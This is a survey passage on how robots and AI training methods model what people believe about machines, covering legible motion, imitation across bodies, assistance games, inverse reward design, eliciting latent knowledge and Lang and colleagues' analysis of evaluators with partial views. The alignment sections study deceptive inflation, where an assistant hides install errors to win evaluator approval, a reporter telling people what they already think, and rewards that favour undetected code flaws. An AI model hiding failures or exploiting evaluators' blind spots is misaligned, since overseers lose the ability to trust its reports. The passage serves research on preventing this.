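Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and could be heading for a goal at (3, 4) or one at (−3, 4). Both are 5 units away, the observer considers them equally likely, and a path's cost is its length. The robot's actual goal is the one at (3, 4).

| Position, reached in a straight line | Distance still to go to the right-hand goal | Distance to the left-hand goal | Probability of the right-hand goal | Extra travel |
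|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (1.2, 1.6), after 2 units towards the goal | 3 | 4.84 | 0.86 | 0 |
| (2, 0), after 2 units sideways | 4.12 | 6.40 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| (10, 0), after 10 units sideways | 8.06 | 13.60 | 0.996 | 13.06 |

The length of the path so far is the same whichever goal the observer has in mind, and so is the distance from the start to the goal, so both cancel and only the remaining distances matter. After the robot moves two units straight towards its goal, the observer gives that goal a probability of exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−4.84)), or about 0.86. Moving two units sideways instead leaves the robot further from both goals, but the gap between the two distances is 2.28 rather than 1.84, so the probability rises to about 0.91. The sideways route adds about 1.1 units of travel.

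Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal over the movement, with more weight on the early part. If the movement lasts for time T, the weight at time t can be T − t. Their planner starts with the predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the score. The path bends away from the other object, much as an animator exaggerates a gesture to make it readable, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate. The closer together the goals are, the further the path has to bend. With three goals in a row, the best path to the middle one is straight, because a swerve either way would suggest one of its neighbours.

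In the last row of the table, the robot wanders 10 units sideways and adds 13 units to a 5-unit journey, yet the formula makes the observer almost certain of its goal. The cost of the path so far cancels, so the formula doesn't account for how little sense the path makes for either goal. A real observer may decide that the robot has malfunctioned or is doing something else, and Dragan and Srinivasa's tests with viewers supported this. They address the problem by limiting the total cost of the path. In the example, a limit of 6 units would rule out the detour through (2, 0), which has a total cost of 6.12, and a limit of 7 would allow it.

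In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), from the Arizona planning group and its circle, changed the model of the observer instead. They added the hypothesis that the observer doesn't know the robot's model at all, under which every behaviour is equally likely. This hypothesis starts with a low probability. If the robot takes a direct path, one of the known goals explains it much better, so the hypothesis's probability stays low. If the robot takes a wild detour that fits none of the known goals, the observer begins to think that they do not understand the robot.

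Their example is an office robot that a manager expects to fetch either coffee or mail. If the robot is fetching coffee, the original formula would favour a route that makes fetching mail impossible, since coffee would be the only option left. But a manager who notices that the route also passes a trash can may wonder if the robot is going to empty it. The original formula works only if the goals the observer considers include the robot's actual goal.

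The legibility formula also requires the planner to know C, the cost that the *observer* expects the robot to minimise. The formula therefore includes a belief about the machine, although the planner treats it as known. Dragan and Srinivasa discovered how hard C is to know when they asked five people how HERB, a two-armed robot at Carnegie Mellon, would reach for an object with another object beside it. Each person imagined a different path. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. They all knew the goal but disagreed about the robot's body and habits. Planning researchers would put these beliefs in the person's model of the robot, and the same beliefs determine how explicable the robot's plan is.

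### The correspondence problem

The people who imagined HERB's reach had to predict how a body unlike their own would move. A robot that learns by watching people has the reverse problem, because it must learn from the movements of a body unlike its own. In a review of robots that imitate humans, Breazeal and Scassellati (2002) divide this task into two questions: what to imitate, and how. If a person paints a wall, a robot could copy the sweep of the arm or it could get paint on the wall. It must then turn what it saw into movements that its own motors can make.

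Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn named this second difficulty the correspondence problem. In their definition, from a 2002 book chapter, the learner watches a demonstrator go from a starting state through a series of subgoals. The learner, whose body may be quite different, must then find actions it can carry out that take it from a corresponding starting state through corresponding subgoals. The subgoals can correspond in states, actions, or effects on the world.

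The choice between matching actions, states and effects matters when the demonstrator and the learner have different bodies. Suppose a tall person puts a cup on a shelf, and the learner is a robot half as tall, on a base that can rise. If the robot matches actions, it turns its shoulder and elbow through the same angles and lets go of the cup well below the shelf. If it matches states, and the state is the height of the hand, it has to raise its base, a movement the person never made. If it matches effects, any movement will do as long as the cup ends up on the shelf. The definition doesn't determine which of these is right, so someone has to supply a measure of similarity.

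Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues (2020), in *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms*, write the problem as follows. The demonstrator passes through states s₁, s₂, … and the learner through states ŝ₁, ŝ₂, …. Each body has its own dynamics:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) for the demonstrator, and ŝₜ₊₁ = f̂(ŝₜ, âₜ) for the learner.

The learner must choose actions âₜ that minimize the total distance Σ d(sₜ, ŝₜ), where *d* measures how different two states are.

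How good an imitation looks depends heavily on what *d* compares. For example, two flat arms could each have two links of length 1 and be fixed at the same shoulder. The demonstrator's upper arm points right and its forearm points up, while the learner's upper arm points up and its forearm points right. Both hands are at (1, 1), so the imitation is perfect if *d* compares only hands. Ebner von Eschenbach and colleagues also compare the directions of the links, with a penalty of (π/2)(1 − cos β) for an angle β between them. Each pair of links here differs by a right angle, which adds about 1.57 per pair and makes the imitation look poor. Comparing only hands might be enough for a welder, but not for a dance teacher, who would care about the elbow.

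In their simulations, the demonstrator was an arm with seven joints, and the learners were copies of it with all but three or four joints locked. The distance measure worked well enough to train the learners to imitate both still poses and movements.

Roboticists can also avoid part of the problem through the way they collect demonstrations. In a widely used survey, Brenna Argall, Sonia Chernova, Manuela Veloso and Brett Browning (2009) separate two steps. The record mapping converts what the teacher experienced and did into the contents of the dataset, and the embodiment mapping converts those contents into what the robot would experience and do. Each step may or may not change the data, which gives four ways to teach a robot.

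| | The recorded actions are ones the robot can use as they are | The recorded actions need translating to the robot's body |
|---|---|---|
| **The dataset holds exactly what the teacher did** | Teleoperation: the teacher controls the robot, and its own sensors record the result | Sensors on the teacher, such as a motion-capture suit |
| **The teacher's actions have to be inferred** | Shadowing: the robot follows the teacher's movements and records itself | Outside observation, such as video of a person |

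Argall and colleagues reserve the word "imitation" for the right-hand column, where an embodiment mapping must convert the recorded actions into ones the robot can perform. Leonardo belongs in that column because its software had to translate a person's pose into the robot's own joints before it could recognise what the person was doing. It learned the translation from sessions in which the person copied the robot's poses. A separate component tracked what the person had seen.

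The separation is natural because the correspondence problem concerns bodies rather than what people believe about them. Both *f* and *f̂* describe what actually happens when a body moves. The equations contain no third function for what the demonstrator *thinks* will happen when the learner moves, and the problem would be just as hard if the demonstrator knew the robot perfectly.

### Imitation across many bodies

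Since about 2023, the largest projects have mostly stopped designing *d* by hand. Instead, they train one large neural network on data from many machines, and the network learns the correspondences. Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration between Google DeepMind and more than 20 institutions, pooled over a million recorded robot movements from 22 kinds of robot. A network trained on the combined data often did better on a particular robot than one trained only on that robot's data, so at least some of what it learned carried over between robots.

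Google DeepMind went further in 2025 with Gemini Robotics 1.5, reporting that a humanoid robot could perform tasks that had appeared in training only with a pair of table-mounted arms, and vice versa. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence and its academic collaborators treated the human body as another kind of body a robot model could learn from. They added video of human hands to the model's training data and found that it began to benefit from the video only after training on sufficiently varied scenes, tasks and robots.

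This is considerable progress on a question that Ebner von Eschenbach and colleagues described in 2020 as having stayed open for decades, but the progress is on the embodiment mapping. These systems learn which robot movement goes with which human or robot movement. They do not separately estimate what the demonstrator believed while making the movement.

### Where the demonstrator's beliefs come in

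A demonstrator's beliefs can spoil a lesson even when the learner translates it perfectly into its own movements. For example, the demonstrator may be wrong about what the learner's body can do. A teacher who thinks a robot's gripper is weak may show it how to slide a heavy pan along the counter instead of lifting it. The robot copies this faithfully and then slides every pan, although it could have lifted them all.

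People can also demonstrate a task by operating the robot through its controls, which is called teleoperation. It is the safest category in Argall and colleagues' table because neither mapping requires any translation, and operators recorded much of the data in the large robot collections this way. But the operator has to predict what each movement of the joystick will do. If they stand facing the robot, its left is their right. If the arm responds late, they may push harder and overshoot. The dataset records exactly what the robot did, including movements the operator did not intend.

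Ebner von Eschenbach and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning avoids the correspondence problem because a robot can pursue the inferred goal with its own body. But an operator's mistakes at the controls can still lead to the wrong inferred goal. If an operator overshoots the cup and knocks over the sugar, a program that assumes they understood the controls will infer that they meant to knock it over.

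### Inferring what a person believes about the controls

Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine supplied the missing third function in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). Dragan, by then at Berkeley, had also co-written the legibility papers and the 2016 paper on assistance games. The 2018 paper starts from the idea that a person who steers a machine badly may be acting sensibly on a false belief about what the controls do, in which case the bad steering is evidence of that belief.

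Reddy, Dragan and Levine turn inverse reinforcement learning around. They give the person tasks whose reward function *r* is known and look for the dynamics that the person seems to have in mind, T̃. This gives the probability of each next state s′, as the person sees it, if they take action *a* in state *s*. Three equations connect T̃ to what the person does:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where s′ follows T̃

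V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q(s, a) is how good the action looks to the person, counting its immediate reward and what they expect to follow. V(s) sums up how good the state looks over all the available actions. The last equation gives the probability that the person takes each action. This probability falls exponentially as the action looks worse to them, so they usually take actions that look good and occasionally take worse ones. The observer in the legibility formula expects a robot's paths to vary in much the same way, but here the roles are reversed and the machine is interpreting the person.

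The program searches for Q and T̃ together, looking for values that make the person's recorded actions probable and applying a penalty wherever Q breaks the first equation. The penalty connects Q to T̃. Without it, the program could explain any action by giving it a high value in Q, and T̃ would have no role. The penalty also means the program doesn't have to solve the whole planning problem again for every version of T̃ it tries.

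For example, suppose a lever has settings from 0 to 4, and each notch moves a robot arm 2 cm. A person who needs to move the arm 4 cm should choose setting 2, but chooses 4. Suppose they believe either that each notch moves the arm 2 cm, which is true, or that it moves the arm 1 cm. Let the value of each final position be minus its distance from the target in centimetres, with no other rewards and no discounting. Someone who believes each notch moves the arm 1 cm expects setting 4 to reach the target exactly, and chooses it with probability 0.64. Someone who knows the truth expects it to overshoot by 4 cm, and chooses it with probability 0.014. This single choice therefore favours the false belief by about 45 to 1.

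The program could not have drawn this conclusion without knowing the target, because a person who understood the lever and wanted to move the arm 8 cm would also choose setting 4. The method therefore begins with known tasks. Using several different tasks helps further, because a false belief has to explain the person's behaviour in all of them. It also helps to assume that people's beliefs are not wildly far from the truth.

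Once the program has T̃, it can help with a task without being given the goal. If the person moves the lever to 3, they presumably expect the arm to move 3 cm. The program instead sends the command that really moves it 3 cm, equivalent to one and a half notches. Alternatively, it can use T̃ in place of the true dynamics when it infers a reward function from later demonstrations. It would then interpret setting 4 as an attempt to move the arm 4 cm, not 8. Reddy, Dragan and Levine tested the method on simulated users and on people playing a moon-landing game.

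Model reconciliation would correct the person's belief by telling them that each notch moves the arm 2 cm. Reddy, Dragan and Levine's software leaves the belief alone and changes how the machine responds. This suits fast manual control, where there is no time for explanations and people may be unable to say what they believe. The software makes the false belief true by moving the arm 1 cm per notch. But someone who has learned how the real lever works by practising on an ordinary arm will choose setting 2 to move the arm 4 cm, and the software, still using its old estimate of their belief, will move it only 2 cm.

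The method also attributes to T̃ any mistake that the equations do not treat as random. A stiff thumb, a misjudged target position or poor planning may produce the same steady overshoot as a false belief about what actions do, and the program would then "correct" a belief the operator does not hold. T̃ covers only beliefs about what actions do. A machine under direct manual control has no goals of its own for the operator to be wrong about, whereas the planning researchers' model of a person's beliefs can include the robot's goals and costs as well as its actions.

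## Alignment research and the beliefs of the human evaluator

Reddy, Dragan and Levine studied people who were steering a machine and could be wrong about its controls. Alignment researchers are usually more concerned with machines that act on their own, while a person demonstrates a task, writes down an objective or grades the result. To infer what the person wants from these demonstrations, objectives and grades, researchers have to assume something about what the person knows, including about the machine.

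### Preferences of people with false beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats human mistakes as random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, pointed out that many mistakes are systematic. For example, if someone smokes every day but wishes they could quit, a program that treats mistakes as random would infer that they prefer to smoke.

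Their own program compares many possible descriptions of a person, each covering what the person likes, what they believe about the world, how strongly they favour immediate rewards, whether they foresee their own temptations and how randomly they act. The program calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each description, then applies Bayes' rule. It models impatience with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1 and steps of one day, a person would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30.

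In one of their examples, a woman called Beth takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The shorter route passes a donut shop, so she may be avoiding temptation. She may also have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident the shop was open, but it gives no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

Beth may be mistaken about a shop, not a machine. Evans and colleagues had no need to model what she knows about the program, because it only watches her and she isn't trying to teach it anything.

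### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the machine a participant in an assistance game. The game has two players, a person and a robot, who both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the person's and robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the person sees the result. From then on, both players see the state and each other's actions. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from finding out θ and the person benefits from helping it do so.

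In their example, the person first chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then chooses to make 90 of either item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, the average of the remaining values, and make 90 paperclips, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. The person could instead make one of each, which is worth 0.04 less at first. If the robot infers from this that θ is near the middle, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. One of each is the better choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

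Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people demonstrate a task as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is generally not the best way to teach, even if the robot expects it. They also showed that an optimal pair of policies can be found that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, which makes the game much easier to solve than most games in which players have private information.

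The person can teach this well only because they know what the robot can make, what it believed at the start and how it will interpret each of their actions. The optimal pair of policies is the best the two could do if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ. Someone who didn't know that the robot could make 50 of each would see no point in making one of each. They would make two paperclips, and the robot would infer a strong preference for paperclips. The game cannot represent this mistake, because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't.

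People may also teach less than a robot expects. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) contrasts literal people, who do not adapt to the robot, with pedagogic people, who choose their actions to teach it. A literal robot responds best to a literal person, while a pedagogic robot expects the person to teach. In any game with a shared reward, a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a literal person. Starting from the second pair, switching to a literal robot cannot lower the score, because that robot responds best to a literal person. Then switching to a pedagogic person cannot lower it either, because that person responds best to a literal robot. Designers who do not know whether people will teach are therefore safer assuming too little teaching than too much.

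Roboticists have also studied the opposite arrangement. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the robot knows the shared payoffs from the start, so it has nothing to learn about what the person wants. The person may have false beliefs about what the pair will gain from each combination of actions, and the model represents these beliefs as a separate table of rewards. The person learns the true rewards over repeated rounds, and the robot takes this learning into account when choosing its actions.

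### Reward functions as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argued that a robot should treat a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only grass and dirt, so it never occurs to her to penalise lava. A robot that optimised her reward function as written would drive through any lava in its way.

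Let w* stand for the weights that Alice really gives to different kinds of terrain, and w̃ for the weights she writes down. M̃ is the environment she has in mind, and φ(ξ) counts how much of each terrain there is on a path ξ. The robot assumes that the probability of her writing w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)]), where ξ follows π(ξ | w̃, M̃).

The expectation is the score, by Alice's real standards, of the path she expects w̃ to produce in M̃. The number β measures how good she is at choosing reward functions, and π is what the paper calls "the designer's model" of how the robot will plan.

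Suppose crossing lava is either harmless or reduces the reward by 10, a detour reduces it by 2, and β is 1. Alice can include a lava penalty that would make the robot take the detour, or leave it out. If she tests the robot only where there is no lava, both versions produce the same path, so she is equally likely to leave out the penalty whether or not lava is harmful. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava, and if it plans cautiously, it takes the detour when it later meets lava. If Alice had tested the robot near lava and still left out the penalty, the odds would be about 2,600 to 1 that lava is harmless.

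Unlike an assistance game, this theory explicitly includes a person's model of the robot. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice correctly expects the robot to plan well, though not perfectly, for whatever reward it receives, and that she is mistaken only about where it will go. They also assume that the robot knows both π and M̃, so it would need a record of the situations Alice considered.

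### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report about people who cannot tell what a machine knows. Its main example is a vault that contains a diamond. A program predicts what the vault's camera will show if the security system carries out a plan, and a person chooses a plan by watching the predicted video. If a plan would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the video would look fine. The program may have represented the theft to predict the video, but the person cannot interpret its internal numbers.

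One response is to train a second program, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People can provide correct answers for training only in cases they understand. A reporter could do well on those cases either by translating the predictor's internal state or by working out what a person would believe after watching the video. The training data cannot separate these strategies, because they give different answers only when the video would fool a person.

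The person in this problem knows what the camera shows and almost nothing about how the predictor represents the world. An accurate model of human beliefs is dangerous here, because a reporter could use it to tell people what they already think. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the report's goal as letting people query what an AI system knows, so that they can give accurate feedback when they see only part of what happened. They regard it as an unsolved problem and instead model what the person believes to interpret the feedback.

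### Grading what the evaluator cannot see

Suppose an RLHF evaluator has to choose between two sequences of states, s and s′. Let G(s) be the total reward of s, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The usual assumption is that the evaluator picks s over s′ with probability

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. If this is right, enough comparisons reveal the difference in value between any two sequences, and therefore which policy is best.

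Lang and colleagues suppose that the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file. B(s | o) is the probability they give to s after seeing o. These probabilities form a matrix **B**, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible sequence. Multiplying **B** by G gives the value that the evaluator expects after each observation, and the choice probability becomes

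σ(β((**B**G)(o) − (**B**G)(o′))).

Their examples involve an assistant that installs software and can discard error messages. In a simplified version, a successful install is worth 6, a failure that leaves an error in the log is worth 0, and a failure whose error is hidden is worth −1. An evaluator who sees no error thinks success is 80% likely and a hidden failure 20% likely, so the row of **B** for a clean log is (0.8, 0, 0.2). The evaluator therefore expects a value of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−1) = 4.6.

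| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value the evaluator expects | Evaluator's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 6 | No error | 4.6 | 1.4 too low |
| Admitted failure | 0 | An error | 0 | None |
| Hidden failure | −1 | No error | 4.6 | 5.6 too high |

With β = 1, an evaluator who saw everything would prefer a hidden failure to an admitted one 27% of the time, but this evaluator prefers the hidden failure 99% of the time. Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it learns that a hidden failure is worth 4.6 more than an admitted one.

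Lang and colleagues write G for the true value of a sequence and G_obs for its apparent value, which is what standard RLHF learns. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. For a whole policy, J, J_obs, Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the averages of G, G_obs, E⁺ and E⁻.

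Suppose half of all installs succeed. The program may also be able to attach a long log that proves an install succeeded, but reading it lowers the value to the user by 1, so a success with the log is worth 5.

| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit failures | 3 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hide failures | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Hide failures and prove successes | 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0 |

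Admitting failures is the best policy, but RLHF produces a policy that hides them if the long log isn't available, and the worst policy in the table if it is.

Hiding failures is a case of deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy such as the best one, if its overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher. The definition doesn't require the program to intend anything. Proving successes is overjustification, in which a policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true value. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next, which would have been a better use of the hour.

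Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. Under that assumption, if RLHF goes wrong in this way and produces a policy with the highest apparent value but not the highest true value, the policy must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with one that has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value.

The reason is quite simple. For every policy,

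J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻.

In the table's last row, for example, 4.8 = 2 + 2.8 − 0. The policy that only looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger. Either its Ē⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its Ē⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues add that direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward predictor, has the same problem.

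### What the evaluator expects of the program

**B** describes the evaluator's beliefs about what happened on one occasion, but those beliefs can depend on a general opinion of the program. Suppose the evaluator knows that half of all installs succeed and thinks there is a 25% chance that the program hides its failures. The probability of a success with a clean log is then 0.5, and the probability of a hidden failure is 0.125, so an install with a clean log has a 0.5/0.625, or 80%, chance of having succeeded. The 80% in the example could therefore come from moderate trust in the program.

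An evaluator who knew that the program hid every failure would expect a clean log to be worth only 2.5, which is what that policy is worth. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the program's policy and reasons perfectly about the task, even if the observations reveal very little. They consider such an evaluator unrealistic, and their main theorems allow **B** to contain any probabilities, however the evaluator arrived at them.

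Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. In one example, the assistant has installed a graphics driver and could then install a second package. The second install will probably fail, so the assistant should stop. But stopping leaves the same log as trying, failing and hiding the error. If a failure lowers the reward by 5 and hiding it lowers the reward by 1 more, an evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is more than 5/6 likely will penalise the assistant more for stopping than for failing visibly. RLHF then trains the assistant to attempt the install and leave any error in the log.

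### When knowing the beliefs is not enough

Suppose the training program knows **B** and interprets the evaluator's choices correctly. In the install example, the choices reveal only that a clean log is worth 4.6 more than an error. If an admitted failure is worth 0, a success is worth *x* and a hidden failure *y*, then

0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 4.6.

The true values, *x* = 6 and *y* = −1, satisfy this equation, but so do 5 and 3, or 4 and 7. Raising *x* by 1 and lowering *y* by 4 never changes the evaluator's choices. If the training program selected 4 and 7, it would train the assistant to fail on purpose and hide the failure.

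Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown in their Theorem 5.2. A set of values G̃ fits all the evaluator's choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both ker **B** and im Γ. The kernel, ker **B**, contains every change in values that leaves the evaluator's expectations the same, such as adding 1 to *x* and subtracting 4 from *y*. The image, im Γ, contains every set of values that could come from adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine G up to a constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best.

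Im Γ helps because a state has the same reward wherever it appears. If one log is ambiguous but the same states also appear in sequences that the evaluator can identify, those sequences may determine the rewards. This removes the ambiguity in one of the paper's two installation examples. It doesn't help in the simplified example here, because success and hidden failure are separate states that the evaluator never sees clearly. It also doesn't help in the paper's other example, where the evaluator sees the same log after a successful install whether or not the program was set to suppress errors.

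In small simulations with known beliefs, using **B** produced the best policy in three out of four cases where standard RLHF had not. But **B** would be enormous for any realistic task, since it contains a probability for every possible history after every possible observation. Lang and colleagues suggested that modeling what people expect about the features of a situation that matter to them would be more practical.

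### Features instead of histories

Lang and Forré (2025) developed this suggestion in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. A feature is a property that someone cares about, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw.

For each possible history ξ, a list of numbers λ(ξ) says how strongly each feature is really present. After observing o, the evaluator believes that the features are present to the degrees in another list, ε(o). If R lists how much the evaluator values each feature, then

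true value: G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ)Rᵢ

evaluator's score: G_O(o) = Σ εᵢ(o)Rᵢ.

A human belief model consists of the features, λ, ε and any limits on what R could be. The training program is supposed to know all of these and to work out R from the scores. The beliefs do not have to be probabilities. ε can differ from λ even when the evaluator sees everything, as when someone reads every line of a proof without noticing that it is wrong. The theory therefore covers evaluators who don't understand what they see as well as those who don't see enough.

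Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the scores determine the true value of every history. This holds whenever every λ(ξ) can be written as a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs ε(o) about different observations. The evaluator doesn't need to be right about any particular observation, provided that their beliefs vary enough and the training program has an accurate model of them.

The install example can be made complete in this way. Suppose the evaluator also grades installs on old computers, where they think a clean log means success only half the time. They score those logs at 2.5, which gives a second equation:

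0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 4.6

0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 2.5.

The only solution is *x* = 6 and *y* = −1. The training program has computed how much the evaluator dislikes hidden failures, although the evaluator has never knowingly seen one.

The training program's estimate of the beliefs will never be exact. Lang, Foote and colleagues had already proved, for their own model, that small enough errors in **B** lead to small errors in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity. The size of the errors in the values depends on how much the evaluator's beliefs differ from one observation to another. If the training program uses 0.81 instead of 0.80 in the first equation, *y* comes out as −0.89, which is close to the true value. But if the evaluator thought that success on old computers was 79% likely instead of 50%, the same error would make *y* about 1.8, and the assistant would learn that hiding a failure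 is better than admitting it.

Lang and Forré also give an example about code. An evaluator grades four pieces of code and fails to notice a vulnerability in one of them. Their scores are compatible with any opinion about vulnerabilities, including that they are desirable. Adding a fifth piece, in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, removes the ambiguity. It can even correct the earlier grade, because the training program also detects the vulnerability that the evaluator missed. The evaluator must spot each kind of flaw at least sometimes, which may be hard to guarantee when the program is more capable than they are.

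### Covering models

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a real person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore look for a substitute that covers the true belief model. Model A covers model B if, for every set of feature values that B allows, A allows a set that gives every history the same true value and every observation the same score. If a covering model is also complete, any set of feature values in it that reproduces the evaluator's scores will give every history the correct value.

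They illustrate this with a hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so they cannot tell which row the hand is in, and they do not care which way round the scene is. A model that lists every arrangement separately covers the evaluator's model, but it leaves an ambiguity because adding 1 to the value of pressing in one position and subtracting 1 in the mirror-image position would not change any score. Requiring mirror images to have equal values removes the ambiguity while still covering the evaluator's model.

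For practical use, Lang and Forré propose building a covering model from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on very broad data. The network's internal activations would take the place of the human features:

1. Collect the evaluator's scores for a varied set of observations.
2. Give each observation to a version of the network that interprets it as the evaluator would, and record its activations.
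3. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the evaluator's score.
4. Give the full record of new behaviour to the unrestricted network, apply the same weights to its activations, and use the result as the reward.

This works only if a single linear formula can translate the network's activations into the person's features, both for what really happened and for what the person believes. Some evidence supports the first half of this. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in a network's activations, and sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting networks, convert activations into readable features in roughly this way.

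Getting the network to share the evaluator's mistakes is harder, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of the proposal. If the evaluator is only missing information, the network can receive the same limited view. The method is then ordinary RLHF, except that the reward predictor sees only what the evaluator saw while it learns from the evaluator's scores. If the evaluator lacks understanding, Lang and Forré suggest telling the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the network.

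Telling the network to think like a person may change its answers without changing its activations. Lang and Forré cite evidence that activations can reveal whether a statement is true even when the network's output is false. If an evaluator praises code because they missed a vulnerability, but the network's activations still register it, the third step could give vulnerabilities a positive weight. The fourth would then reward the assistant for producing them. Lang and Forré left testing the proposal to later experiments.

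### Later work on assistance games and preference inference

The evaluators in these theories take no part in the task beyond grading behaviour. Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell (2024) returned to assistance games, using a version in which both players see only part of the situation. According to Lang and Forré, the person in this version forms rational beliefs using prior knowledge of what the machine's policy might be. The person's view of the machine may therefore be uncertain, but it is not mistaken.

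Emmons and colleagues studied games in which a machine shares a person's goals, and found that the machine would sometimes still interfere with what the person sees. For example, it might hide a fact to learn the person's preferences from what they choose without knowing it. This particular incentive disappears if the person can tell the machine what they want. Lang and Forré suggest extending such games to people with faulty beliefs, so that the games could be used to study deception as well as uncertainty.

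In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer preferences by watching someone who is still learning a task. They consider one kind of learner who does almost as well on average, in the long run, as if they had known the best strategy from the start, and another who gradually comes to choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. For each, they prove either that a method can recover the person's preferences to a guaranteed standard or that no such guarantee is possible. Someone getting used to a new machine might fit either description, but the theory models how their choices improve without separately representing what they believe about the machine.

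## How far the definitions agree

A person can be wrong about what a machine can do, what it is trying to do or what it has just done. Planning, robotics and alignment researchers each built theories around some of these mistakes but not others. Their theories also differ in how the machine finds out what the person believes and what it does in response.

| Theory | What the belief is about | Given or learned | What the machine does with it |
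|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability | The robot's facts, actions, costs and goals | Either | Conforms to it |
| Model reconciliation | The robot's facts, actions, costs and goals | Given | Corrects it by explaining |
| Goal alignment (Mechergui and Sreedharan) | The robot's starting facts and actions | Given | Infers the person's goal from mistaken advice |
| Leonardo's two sets of records | Where objects are | Computed from what the person could see | Infers the person's goal and helps |
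| Legible motion | The robot's goal and the costs of its movements | Costs given, belief about the goal computed | Signals its goal |
| Correspondence problem | No belief, only two bodies | Neither | Translates movements |
| Reddy, Dragan and Levine's method | What the controls do | Learned from known tasks | Reinterprets commands |
| Assistance games | No false belief | Neither | Learns what the person wants |
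| Inverse reward design | How and where the robot will plan | Given | Treats the reward function as evidence |
| Belief matrix (Lang and colleagues) | What happened | Given | Reinterprets feedback |
| Feature beliefs (Lang and Forré) | Which features were present | Given, or approximated with a neural network | Reinterprets feedback |

### The tea example in four notations

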